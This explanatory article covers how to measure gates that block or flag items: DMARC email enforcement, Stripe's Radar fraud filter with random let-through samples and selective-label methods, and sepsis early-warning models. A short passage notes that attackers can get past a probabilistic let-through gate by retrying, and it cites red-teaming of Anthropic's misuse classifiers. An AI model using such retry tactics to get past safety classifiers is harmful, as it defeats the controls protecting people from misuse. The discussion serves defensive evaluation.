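Since February 2024, Google has required domains that send at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to publish a DMARC policy, but a policy of "none" is enough (DMARC Report, *Understanding the pct tag (percentage tag) in DMARC*). Yahoo introduced a similar rule for bulk senders at the same time, and Microsoft followed in 2025.

These rules give senders a strong reason to publish a DMARC record but no reason to enforce it. Still, an owner who has to set up DMARC anyway may ask for reports, discover how often others forge the domain, and decide to enforce. In *DMARC Aggregate Reporting*, Brotman (2026) expects owners to be more willing to use "quarantine" and "reject" when they can see the effects of their policies. The two scans can't show whether this happened because they predate the rules, and there is no before-and-after count like the federal one.

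Future scans could make enforcement appear to fall when it hasn't. Suppose 100 domains have DMARC records and 50 of them enforce. If the rules lead another 100 to publish "none", the enforcing share of DMARC domains falls from 50% to 25%. If ten of the new domains later move to "reject", the share rises only to 30%, even though 60 domains now enforce. To measure the effect on enforcement, a researcher would have to follow the same domains over time, or at least divide the number of enforcing domains by the number of all domains that send mail.

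### Enforcing for a percentage of messages

The 2015 version of DMARC had a "pct" tag for enforcing a policy gradually. A domain owner who set the policy to "quarantine" and pct to 10 was asking mail providers to quarantine 10% of the messages that failed DMARC. CISA's guidance includes a 13-step plan from Google that starts at "none", increases "quarantine" from 1% to 100%, and then does the same with "reject". To meet the federal deadline, agencies had to reach "reject" at 100%.

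Enforcing the policy on a small percentage of failing mail limits the damage from a mistake but may not reveal it. If an invoicing system sends 40 messages a month and all of them fail authentication, there is a 67% chance that a 1% stage affects none of them. The aggregate reports would already have shown all 40 failures while the policy was set to "none". A partial stage mainly adds information about how people react to missing mail, so it must affect enough messages for someone to notice.

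The pct tag also didn't work reliably. Herr and Levine report that mail providers usually applied it inaccurately unless the value was 0 or 100, and that implementations differed widely. Cloudflare can choose which of its own servers receive a change, but a domain owner depends on thousands of providers to select the right share of messages.

A value of 0 also turned out to be useful because some mailing lists and providers responded to it by rewriting the "From" line. By comparing reports from before and after the change, an owner could estimate how much mail might fail under enforcement because it still passed through intermediaries that didn't rewrite that line.

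The revised standard therefore replaces pct with a test tag, "t", that is either on or off. When it is on, the domain owner asks providers to apply the policy one level below the published one, so "reject" becomes "quarantine" and "quarantine" becomes "none". The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, published the revision in three parts on 20 May 2026, as announced in *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). The main part is a Proposed Standard, whereas the 2015 version was only informational.

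Old records could now have a stronger effect than their owners intended. Providers that follow the new standard ignore tags it doesn't define, so they should read "reject" with a pct of 10 as "reject" for every failing message. An owner who paused a rollout at a low percentage should remove the tag and choose a policy that is safe for all mail. Owners can still enforce in stages by giving subdomains their own policies. For example, a company could send newsletters from one subdomain and enforce there first, while keeping the main domain at "none".

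### What an exit rule needs

The federal result suggests that setting a deadline makes a large difference. The deadline should leave enough time for the reports to cover infrequent mailings, or the owner should list those mailings in advance and test them separately. The company in the example might allow six months and send its annual mailing to a few test addresses during that time.

One person should be responsible for the decision and able to get changes from other departments. In the example, the IT department can read the reports, but only the people who hired the payroll provider can insist that it sign its mail properly. Regular progress reports, like the monthly ones in the federal directive, would show early if nobody is doing this work.

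The rule also needs a limit on unexplained failures, but limiting the overall failure rate works badly. After the company has fixed its senders, 3.6% of messages still fail, mostly because of forgeries. If spammers sent 100,000 forgeries a month instead of 3,000, the failure rate would be 51%. A rule that required a failure rate below 1% would keep the most heavily forged domains in observe-only mode the longest.

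A better limit counts only failing messages that might be legitimate. The company could require an explanation for every source with more than 100 failing messages a month, and require known legitimate failures to stay below 1% of legitimate mail. It could then start enforcing while 0.6% of its legitimate mail still fails. The rule should also require that the reports include the usual volume of passing mail, because if no reports arrive, the failure count is zero and meets any limit.

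Finally, someone has to choose a default policy in advance, in case the date arrives without a decision. The default can be "reject" for a domain that sends no mail, but "quarantine" is probably safer for one that does, because recipients can still recover a message. A domain whose users depend on mailing lists may need an exemption. Requiring a public explanation, as the Dutch do, would make such exemptions visible, and giving each one an expiry date would force the owner to recheck the reports.

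## Stripe's fraud filter: learning about payments that were blocked

Once a payment company starts blocking payments, it never finds out whether the ones it blocked were fraudulent. Email is different because mail providers can keep reporting forged messages after they start refusing them, so a domain owner still sees what is being blocked.

Stripe processes online payments for businesses, and its fraud filter, Radar, scores every payment and can block it. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would include about 1,000 fraudulent ones and about 1,000 false blocks, so even if Radar caught all the fraud, only about half of its blocks would be correct. The 0.1% must be an estimate, since nobody can observe what would have happened to a payment that Radar stopped.

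When a fraudulent payment goes through, the cardholder eventually disputes it, and the business that made the sale loses the money. Stripe trains its model to predict these disputes, but a blocked payment can't produce one. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk he gave while working at Stripe, Manapat explains how not knowing which blocked payments would have been disputed makes it harder to measure a gate and train its successor.

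### What a retrained model forgets

Manapat describes a team that trains a model on payments from January to September, tests it on October's, and starts blocking every payment that scores above 50. The team leaves out the latest two months because disputes take time to arrive. A year later, it repeats the same steps with new data, and the second model does much worse. The second model's training data comes from a period when the first model was already blocking payments. Fraudsters also change their methods, but Manapat doesn't think this explains such a large drop.

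An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a month's payments fall into four groups, depending on whether the customer is new and whether the payment came through a proxy, a service that hides the buyer's location:

| Group | Payments | Fraudulent | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New customer, proxy | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| Returning customer, proxy | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| New customer, no proxy | 300,000 | 120 | 0.04% |
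| Returning customer, no proxy | 698,000 | 80 | 0.01% |

The first gate blocks the top group, new customers with a proxy, which stops 780 of the 1,000 frauds. The allowed payments then include none from this group, so a second model has to estimate the group's risk from the other three. If the model combines the two warning signs as a simple logistic regression does, it estimates a 7% chance of fraud instead of 78%. With a threshold of 50%, the second gate would allow the whole group, and the number of fraudulent payments allowed would rise from 220 a month to 1,000.

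Testing the second model on allowed payments wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same group is missing from the test. If the team later retrained on a month when these payments went through, the third model would block them again, and the fourth might repeat the second's mistake.

The team could instead label every blocked payment as fraud. The second gate would then keep blocking the group, but its training data would also label the 220 legitimate payments as fraud, so retraining would never correct those false blocks.

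Retraining on filtered data can fail even when nobody changes their behaviour. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example that can be applied to a lender with two types of applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender's model predicts repayment using one adjustable number, which can range from zero to some maximum. Raising the number makes the model more confident that the first type will repay and equally confident that the second won't. The second type makes up 90% of applicants, so with complete data the best setting is zero, which gives both types a 50% chance of repaying. But at any higher setting, the lender rejects the second type. It then has repayment data only on the first type, and retraining raises the number to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying,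 although all of them would.

### A random let-through sample

Manapat's remedy is to allow a small random share of the payments the gate would block, and wait to see which ones are disputed. Suppose the gate would block 10,000 payments, the operator lets through 5% of them at random, and 300 of those 500 prove fraudulent. The estimated precision is then 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

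The operator can also use the sample to estimate the miss rate. In Manapat's example, 100,000 of a million payments score above 50. The operator lets a sample of 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among all the high-scoring payments. Disputes reveal another 10,000 frauds among the 900,000 low-scoring payments. The gate therefore misses 10,000 of about 90,000 frauds, or 11%. This estimate is possible because cardholders report the frauds that the gate misses. The gates on AI agents in earlier sections have no equally reliable source of reports.

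If the operator lets some payments through more often than others, each one has to count for a different number of payments. A payment with probability p of going through gets a weight of 1/p, a method known as inverse-probability weighting:

estimated precision = total weight of fraudulent let-throughs / total weight of all let-throughs

When the gate lets through 5% of would-be blocks, each of those payments has a weight of 20 and represents itself and 19 others that the gate blocked. On average the weights give the right total, because each would-be block has a probability p of adding 1/p to the count. In training, the operator uses the same weights for the let-through payments and a weight of one for every ordinary payment. In the proxy example, a 5% sample would include about 50 payments from the top group, 39 of them fraudulent. With weights of 20, these would represent 1,000 payments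 and 780 frauds, so the second model could learn the correct fraud rate.

An operator can use the same records to test a new threshold. In another of Manapat's examples, two payments that were let through score above 50. One is legitimate, with a weight of 4, and the other is fraudulent, with a weight of 5, so the estimated precision at a threshold of 50 is 5/9, or 56%. The legitimate payment scores below 62, so raising the threshold to 62 would increase the estimated precision to 100%. Two payments are far too few for a real decision, but with enough of them an operator can compare any number of thresholds and models on the same data, whereas an ordinary A/B test compares only the versions that are running. For each payment, the operator has to record the score, the probability of letting it through, the gate's original verdict and what happened.

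### Choosing the probabilities

Manapat recommends letting through more payments that score just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. This lets less fraud through, but it can make the overall estimate much less precise.

Take the same 10,000 would-be blocks. Suppose 4,000 of them score between 50 and 80, with a fraud rate of 30%, and 6,000 score above 80, with a fraud rate of 80%. The operator can let through 5% of everything, or 12% of the lower band and one in 300 of the upper band. Both samples contain 500 payments:

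| | 5% of both bands | 12% and one in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Let through, scores 50 to 80 | 200 | 480 |
| Let through, scores above 80 | 300 | 20 |
| Fraudulent payments admitted | 300 | 160 |
| Margin of error on precision, scores 50 to 80 | ±6 points | ±4 points |
| Margin of error on overall precision | ±4 points | ±11 points |

The second design is better for deciding whether to raise the threshold a little, and it lets through about half as much fraud. But its overall estimate depends heavily on 20 payments that are each counted as 300.

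Smaller probabilities make this much worse. Each fraudulent would-be block adds (1 − p)/p to the variance of the estimated number of frauds, which is 19 at a probability of 5% and 9,999 at one in 10,000. Manapat shows a chart in which precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window jumped sharply whenever a payment with a very high weight entered or left the window. For example, if the other let-through payments in a window have a total weight of 10,000 and 60% of that weight is fraudulent, one legitimate payment with a weight of 10,000 would reduce the estimated precision from 60% to 30%. Setting a minimum probability would limit these jumps. In *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen*, Egg (2025) also treats the variance of such weights as a problem to solve at another payment company.

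The margins above assume that the payments are independent, but a fraudster whose card fails may try it ten times in a row. Manapat therefore recommends allowing or blocking a whole checkout session instead of single payments. If the 500 let-through payments came from only 50 people with ten payments each, and each person's payments all had the same outcome, the margin would be about 14 points instead of 4.

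### Hidden factors and selective labels

Lenders, judges and doctors also face the problem of selective labels, but they often can't randomise their decisions. They then need methods that rely on assumptions about why some outcomes are missing, mainly about whether the earlier decisions depended on information that isn't in the data. If a lender always follows a score computed from recorded features, it can in principle account for how it selected applicants. But if a loan officer also considered something they noticed in the interview, two applicants who look identical in the data may carry different risks. With a let-through sample, the operator knows each payment's chance of going through because it set that chance, so hidden factors don't bias the selection.

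Credit scoring has a long tradition of "reject inference", meaning methods for using the data of rejected applicants. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, tested several on data from Monedo, an online lender. Monedo had approved 1,967 loans at random, which gave the researchers a let-through sample of the whole applicant population. In this sample 66% of the loans went bad, compared with 39% of the loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way. The last column shows what share of loans would go bad if a lender approved the 20% to 40% of applicants with the best scores:

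| Method | Treatment of rejected applicants | If hidden factors affected approval | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | Trains only on approved loans | Biased | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | Assumes nobody would have repaid | Mislabels everyone who would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Hard cutoff | Labels them with a model trained on approved loans | Repeats that model's errors | 24.6% |
| Parceling | Assumes a higher default rate in each score range | Works if the analyst guesses the increase correctly | 24.0% |
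| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble the full population | Can't correct for them | 23.5% |
| Heckman model | Models approval and repayment together | Designed for them, with strict statistical assumptions | 23.8% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only a selected few | Improved on ignoring rejects in simulations | 22.1% |

Most of the methods are barely better than ignoring rejected applicants, and labelling them all as bad is much worse. If Monedo normally approved 30% of applicants, then by these figures, about 22% of those it rejected would have repaid. The best method was Kozodoi and colleagues' bias-aware self-learning, but in simulations it recovered only about a quarter of the loss from missing outcomes. The Heckman model beat it only when staff overrode more than 20% of the scorecard's decisions for hidden reasons, and did very badly when there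 were no overrides.

The missing outcomes caused larger errors in measurement. In the simulations, a test on approved applicants predicted that about 1% of new loans would go bad, but 21% did. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced this error by repeatedly filling in rejected applicants' outcomes using the current scorecard's probabilities, then averaging the results. They estimate that better measurement would earn a lender $29.27 more per loan and better training $2.97 more, based on an average loan of $375 and a loss of half its value on default. The method works less well when hidden factors influenced approval, but in their simulations it still did better than ignoring the rejected applicants.

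Valdrighi and colleagues train the model against the worst case within a range of repayment probabilities, rather than guessing whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. They assume that the operator knows a range containing the true probability for each type of rejected applicant. The resulting error is at most proportional to the share of applicants rejected multiplied by the average width of their ranges. Wide enough ranges can allow for hidden factors, but a range from 0% to 100% gives little protection. The guarantee no longer holds if a range is too narrow to include the true probability.

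### Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers

In bail decisions, a court learns whether a defendant would commit a crime or miss a hearing only if a judge releases them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, introduces a method called contraction that uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to comply with bail. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 12 fail. The researcher uses an algorithm to pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90. If eight of those ten were among the 18 who failed, releasing only the other 80 would have led to ten failures, two fewer than under the stricter judge.

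Contraction can be used even when judges have information that the algorithm lacks, but only if the judges receive similar cases. It also gives no information about the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained. In their 2018 study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues add that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, so an algorithm could look better than a judge only because its goal is narrower.

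A payment company can't reliably use businesses with lenient fraud settings in place of lenient judges, because businesses don't receive customers at random. A seller of phones, for example, probably attracts more fraud than a bakery. Within one business that uses a single threshold, every payment is held to the same standard, so there is no leniently treated group to learn from. The company can create one by letting through a random sample of the payments it would otherwise block.

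Without such a sample, an operator can still bound the effect of a new gate, using a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*. A gate that is stricter than the current one is easy to test on past data, because every payment it would allow has a known outcome. If a looser gate would allow 2,000 payments that the current gate blocks, their outcomes are unknown, so the number of additional fraudulent payments could be anywhere from zero to 2,000. A 5% let-through sample would include about 100 of these payments. If 30 were fraudulent, the estimate would be about 600 fraudulent payments, give or take 180.

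Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate these limits without any assumption about hidden factors. They do assume that each outcome depends only on the decision about that case, not on who made it or what happened to other cases. Fraudsters who try another card after a block violate this assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also finds only limits, for certain measures of error, if the original decision-maker may have had extra information. An exact answer requires that no hidden factor affected both the decision and the outcome, and that every type of case had a real chance of approval.

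That last condition can fail even if the data contain everything relevant. If a gate has blocked every new customer who used a proxy, reweighting the allowed payments can't show how risky that group is. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* discusses why standard corrections often fail even without hidden factors, and suggests using experts' decisions as substitute labels where the experts consistently agree, though this fails if they all make the same mistake.

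Theorists call one-sided feedback "apple tasting", because a person learns whether an apple is good only by biting into it. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner chooses which item to judge next and sees the true label only after a positive prediction. For a payment gate, a positive prediction would mean allowing the payment. The learner succeeds if its mistakes become an ever smaller share of its decisions. The simplest form assumes that some rule in a known set is always right. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) similarly assumes that a fixed function of the visible features determines every label. Neither assumption holds if two card payments with identical data can have different outcomes. Stripe also can't choose the order in which payments arrive.

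### The harm that a sample admits

The main objection to a let-through sample is that it deliberately allows harm. In the first example, the operator admits about 300 fraudulent payments to measure the gate's precision. Manapat imagines a risk team that budgets $10,000 a month for this purpose. If the average fraud costs $100, the budget covers 100 frauds. If 60% of the payments the gate would block are fraudulent, the operator could let through about 167 of them a month and measure precision to within about 7 points. The businesses that made the sales would bear the loss unless the payment company reimbursed them.

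This seems acceptable for card fraud because each loss is limited and someone can repay it, but it isn't acceptable for a gate that stops people from getting help with a biological weapon, where letting through a single request could do enormous and irreversible harm. Any sample of such requests large enough to measure anything would be too large to tolerate.

Attackers can also exploit the sample by trying again. If the gate lets each attempt through with a probability of 5%, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting past it at least once. Even with a probability of one in 10,000, about 20 of the red-teamers' 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's classifiers would have got past because of the sample alone, if the classifiers had flagged nearly all of them. Only one serious attack actually succeeded. An operator can make the random choice once per card or account and keep the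 result, so that trying again doesn't help, but an attacker can still open more accounts.

### Sampling only near the threshold

Letting through only payments just above the threshold is cheaper. If the operator set the threshold with the cost formula and the scores are well calibrated, allowing a payment exactly at the threshold has the same expected cost as blocking it, so allowing the first few payments above it adds almost nothing to the expected cost. This is a good way to decide whether to raise the threshold slightly.

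But it gives no information about items with high scores, and a model can wrongly give high scores to a whole group. For example, a gate might give very high scores to legitimate customers who have recently moved abroad, and a sample restricted to scores between 50 and 60 would never include them. A catastrophic misuse gate also shouldn't rely on the expected cost being equal, because that calculation depends on the scores being well calibrated, which is what the sample is supposed to check.

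### Human review and planted cases

Reviewers can read blocked items without letting any of them through. This probably works best when the harm is visible in the item, as with a request for instructions to make a weapon. A payment is harder to judge, because a reviewer usually can't tell whether the cardholder made it. The labels are only as accurate as the judgments of the people who supply them, as with the denials used to test Claude Code's auto mode. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a medical study, uses experts' guesses only for patients whose outcome is uncertain and keeps standard measures for the others. Separating the cases this way would be sensible for a payment gate too.

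A small let-through sample can make human review more useful by measuring how often reviewers are wrong. Suppose reviewers judge the 500 let-through payments before any disputes arrive. They call 90% of the fraudulent ones fraud, but also 20% of the legitimate ones. In a later month without a sample, they call 69% of blocked payments fraud. The corrected estimate of the share that was fraudulent is (69 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 70%. This assumes that the reviewers' error rates haven't changed, which is doubtful if the fraudsters have switched to a new method.

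Operators can also plant harmless test cases to look for false blocks, just as red-teamers use harmful ones to look for misses. This doesn't require any real harm to occur, so it suits testing for catastrophic misuse, but it has the same blind spots as red-teaming. Real payments are also hard to imitate, because Radar uses thousands of features, such as how often banks have declined a card in the past day, and a new test card has no such history.

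### A second gate behind the first

Letting through a sample of the items a gate would block does less harm if another gate checks them afterwards. Card payments already have this protection. Stripe's *Optimizing payments at scale* places authentication and authorisation after the fraud check, and the customer's bank can still refuse the payment at authorisation.

But the second gate also hides outcomes. Suppose the filter lets 500 payments through, the bank refuses 100 of them, and 240 of the remaining 400 are fraudulent. Precision is 60% among the payments with known outcomes, but for all 500 it could be from 48% to 68%. For decisions about money, 48% may be the most relevant figure, because the bank would have stopped any fraud among the 100 it refused anyway. An operator can also use the second gate's verdicts as labels, but this won't reveal mistakes that both gates make.

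Sometimes an operator can let an item continue without letting it do harm. A shop could accept a suspicious payment and delay delivery until the cardholder has had time to notice the charge, though legitimate customers would have to wait too. A company that runs a language model could have it answer a random sample of blocked requests and show the answers only to reviewers. This would show whether the model would have given dangerous help, but the company would need to store the answers as carefully as other dangerous material.

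## Hospital early-warning models: when acting on an alert changes the outcome

Hospitals record every patient's outcome, whereas a payment company never learns what would have happened with a payment it blocks. But a doctor's response to an alert can change that outcome. If a flagged patient gets early treatment and recovers, the record looks the same as if the patient had never been in danger.

An early-warning model uses a patient's health record to estimate the patient's risk of deteriorating, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score exceeds a threshold. Because the model prompts staff to act instead of blocking an action, enforcement here means showing them the alerts. In observe-only mode, which hospitals call a silent trial, the model scores current patients but clinicians don't see the results, so the scores can't influence treatment.

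### What silent trials find and leave out

A silent trial can reveal faults that don't appear in tests on old records. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than guessing. The live patients differed from those in the development data in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two sets of silent-trial data.

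Silent running can also expose a badly chosen training set, according to *DEPLOYR* (2023), a paper on software for running models inside hospital record systems. For example, if researchers left out patients who later moved to another hospital, the live model would still have to score such patients, because nobody knows in advance who will move.

*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers groups that introduced deterioration models in adult hospitals. Of the groups, 71% reported silent or other prospective evaluations. The silent evaluations lasted two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. Only two groups reported the same performance measures before and after going live, so most of the others could not directly tell whether the alerts had changed the results.

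All the groups that reported lower mortality had run small clinical trials, compared with half of the groups overall. Of the groups that reported lower mortality, 75% had run silent evaluations, hardly more than the 71% overall. This doesn't mean silent evaluations are useless, since a group without a clinical trial would struggle to demonstrate lower mortality.

Healthcare also has no agreed way to run a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found inconsistent terms and reporting and no formal guidance. Even a long silent trial can't show how staff would respond to a model's predictions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at the children's hospital GOSH, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions.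 Because clinicians never saw the predictions, the run could test the model's accuracy but not whether using it would improve care.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are less likely to die, so hospitals want to recognise sepsis quickly. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes health-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

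*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model using past scores from the University of Michigan's hospital. The study covered 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. It excluded stays in which the model could have triggered an alert, so it resembles an analysis of silent-trial data.

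The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, or 67%, so only 12% of the flagged stays were sepsis cases. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics in most of the 843 cases. Wong and colleagues found only 183 in which they hadn't, about one in every 38 flagged stays.

Epic's own tests had given much better results, partly because the company defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and relied on billing codes. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit attending physicians and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Raising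 the threshold would reduce false alerts but increase the share of missed cases above 67%.

### Scores that reflect the clinicians' suspicion

The Epic model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis may order antibiotics hours before the patient meets the formal criteria, and that order can raise the model's score. The prediction then looks early compared with the criteria, even though the doctor has already acted.

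A model could score well by relying on clinicians' orders, without detecting sepsis itself. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and doctors order blood cultures for 40 of them and for 60 of the others. A model that flagged every patient with a blood culture order would have a sensitivity (the share of cases caught) of 80% and a precision of 40%, but its alerts would give doctors no new information. A silent trial that compared scores only with the final diagnosis wouldn't reveal this, because hiding the scores from clinicians doesn't stop their orders from affecting the scores.

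Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for this in 77,582 stays at the same hospital, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before a cutoff and repeated the analysis with earlier cutoffs. The strictest one excluded every score after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test:

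| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

At the strictest cutoff, precision is about equal to the share of all stays that involved sepsis, so flagging patients at random would have been about as precise. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

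Earlier predictions are also harder, which explains part of the drop in AUROC. Patients who developed sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when clinicians placed their first order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the comparison is fair, about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop came from having to predict earlier, and the remaining 0.06 came from its reliance on what clinicians had done.

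Differences in how long patients were scored may have lowered the AUROC of both models, so a value below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the model rated sepsis patients as safer. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, whereas those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five, and a patient with more hours of scores has more chances of a high one. The cutoff may also be too strict, since doctors order lactate tests for other reasons and may still benefit from an alert afterwards. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics any sooner when a hospital used the model.

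### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Hospitals train it on their own patients' data, and it predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. Its inputs still include medicines given to patients, so its predictions could still partly reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

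Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They chose the threshold at each that would catch 60% of cases:

| Health system | Threshold | Precision | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians' first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 0.82 | 0.80 |
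| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Excluding scores after the first relevant order made much less difference for the new version than for the old one, which suggests that the new version relies less on clinicians' suspicion. Each hospital also needs to calibrate its own threshold. At Michigan, for example, a threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases, perhaps far fewer.

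The 60% leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the model would catch about 42% of all cases there. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts for each patient who met the criteria within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but not the share that are false.

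The time of a Sepsis-3 diagnosis may also be too late a target. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition. At Emory, the new model's median warning for the cases it caught came only 1.9 hours before the definition was met. These were different patients, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a model can warn before a patient meets the definition and still be later than clinicians would have started treatment.

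Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### What changes when alerts go live

The four health systems tested the new version while it was sending alerts, so its own alerts may have affected the results. To see how, take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The model flags 80 of these, along with 120 others. In a silent trial, nobody acts on the flags. Once alerts go live, suppose that treatment saves half of the 80:

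| | Silent | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who don't | 120 | 160 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80 of 100, or 80% | 40 of 60, or 67% |
| Measured precision | 80 of 200, or 40% | 40 of 200, or 20% |

The model gives every patient the same score as before. Its measured performance falls because 40 successful warnings now count as false alarms. If s is the sensitivity in the silent trial and e is the share of correctly flagged patients whom treatment saves, then

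measured sensitivity = s(1 − e) / (s(1 − e) + 1 − s)

measured precision = silent precision × (1 − e)

The model appears worse as the treatment becomes more effective. If treatment saved 90% of the flagged patients, measured sensitivity would be 29% and precision 4%. If it saved all of them, both would be zero. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch it off when it was helping patients most.

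Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under the version of Sepsis-3 that Wong and colleagues used in 2026, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians order a culture and give antibiotics. An alert may lead clinicians to do both for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause, and the alert then counts as a correct prediction.

Suppose this happens to 40 of the 120 patients whom the model wrongly flagged. The record now shows 80 flagged cases, of which 40 are real, and 20 unflagged cases. The total of 100 cases, the measured sensitivity of 80% and the precision of 40% are all the same as in the silent trial. These figures don't show that treatment saved 40 people or that another 40 received the wrong diagnosis.

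Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy. They note that the rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. The earlier use of alerts is fairly reassuring evidence that staff behaviour did not change much. The stable rate is weaker evidence, because prevented cases and added ones can cancel out, as in the example. The comparison between versions may also favour the new one, because the old version ran silently and only the new version's alerts could influence diagnoses.

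### Recalibrating and retraining on live data

Recalibrating the model on live data can undo its benefit. In the silent trial, 40% of the flagged patients deteriorated, but after the alerts went live only 20% did. A recalibrated model would therefore give this group a risk of 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only for risks above 30%, it stops sending them for these patients, and 80 deteriorate again. The next recalibration restores the alerts:

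| Period | Predicted risk for the group | Alerts | Deteriorations among the 200 | Deteriorations among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 40 | 60 |
| 2 | 20% | No | 80 | 100 |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 40 | 60 |

The 20% is a correct forecast for patients who get an alert and treatment. Using it to decide who needs the alert is a mistake, because that decision depends on the patient's risk without an alert.

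Lowering the threshold to bring measured sensitivity back to 80% also works badly. If treatment also saved half of the newly flagged patients who would otherwise deteriorate, the model would have to catch about 89 of the original 100 to reach that figure. Staff would get many more false alerts, even though the model had not become worse at detecting deterioration.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the more a model improves outcomes, the faster it seems to degrade, and that refitting isn't always the right response. They reason from how the data arise and don't measure the effect in a hospital.

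In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, Vaid and colleagues (2023) simulated how much a model degrades when it is retrained on data that includes patients whose outcomes changed because clinicians acted on its predictions. They used records of about 130,000 intensive care admissions at two US health systems and varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well treatment worked. After one retraining, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it leaves unflagged), with the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths.

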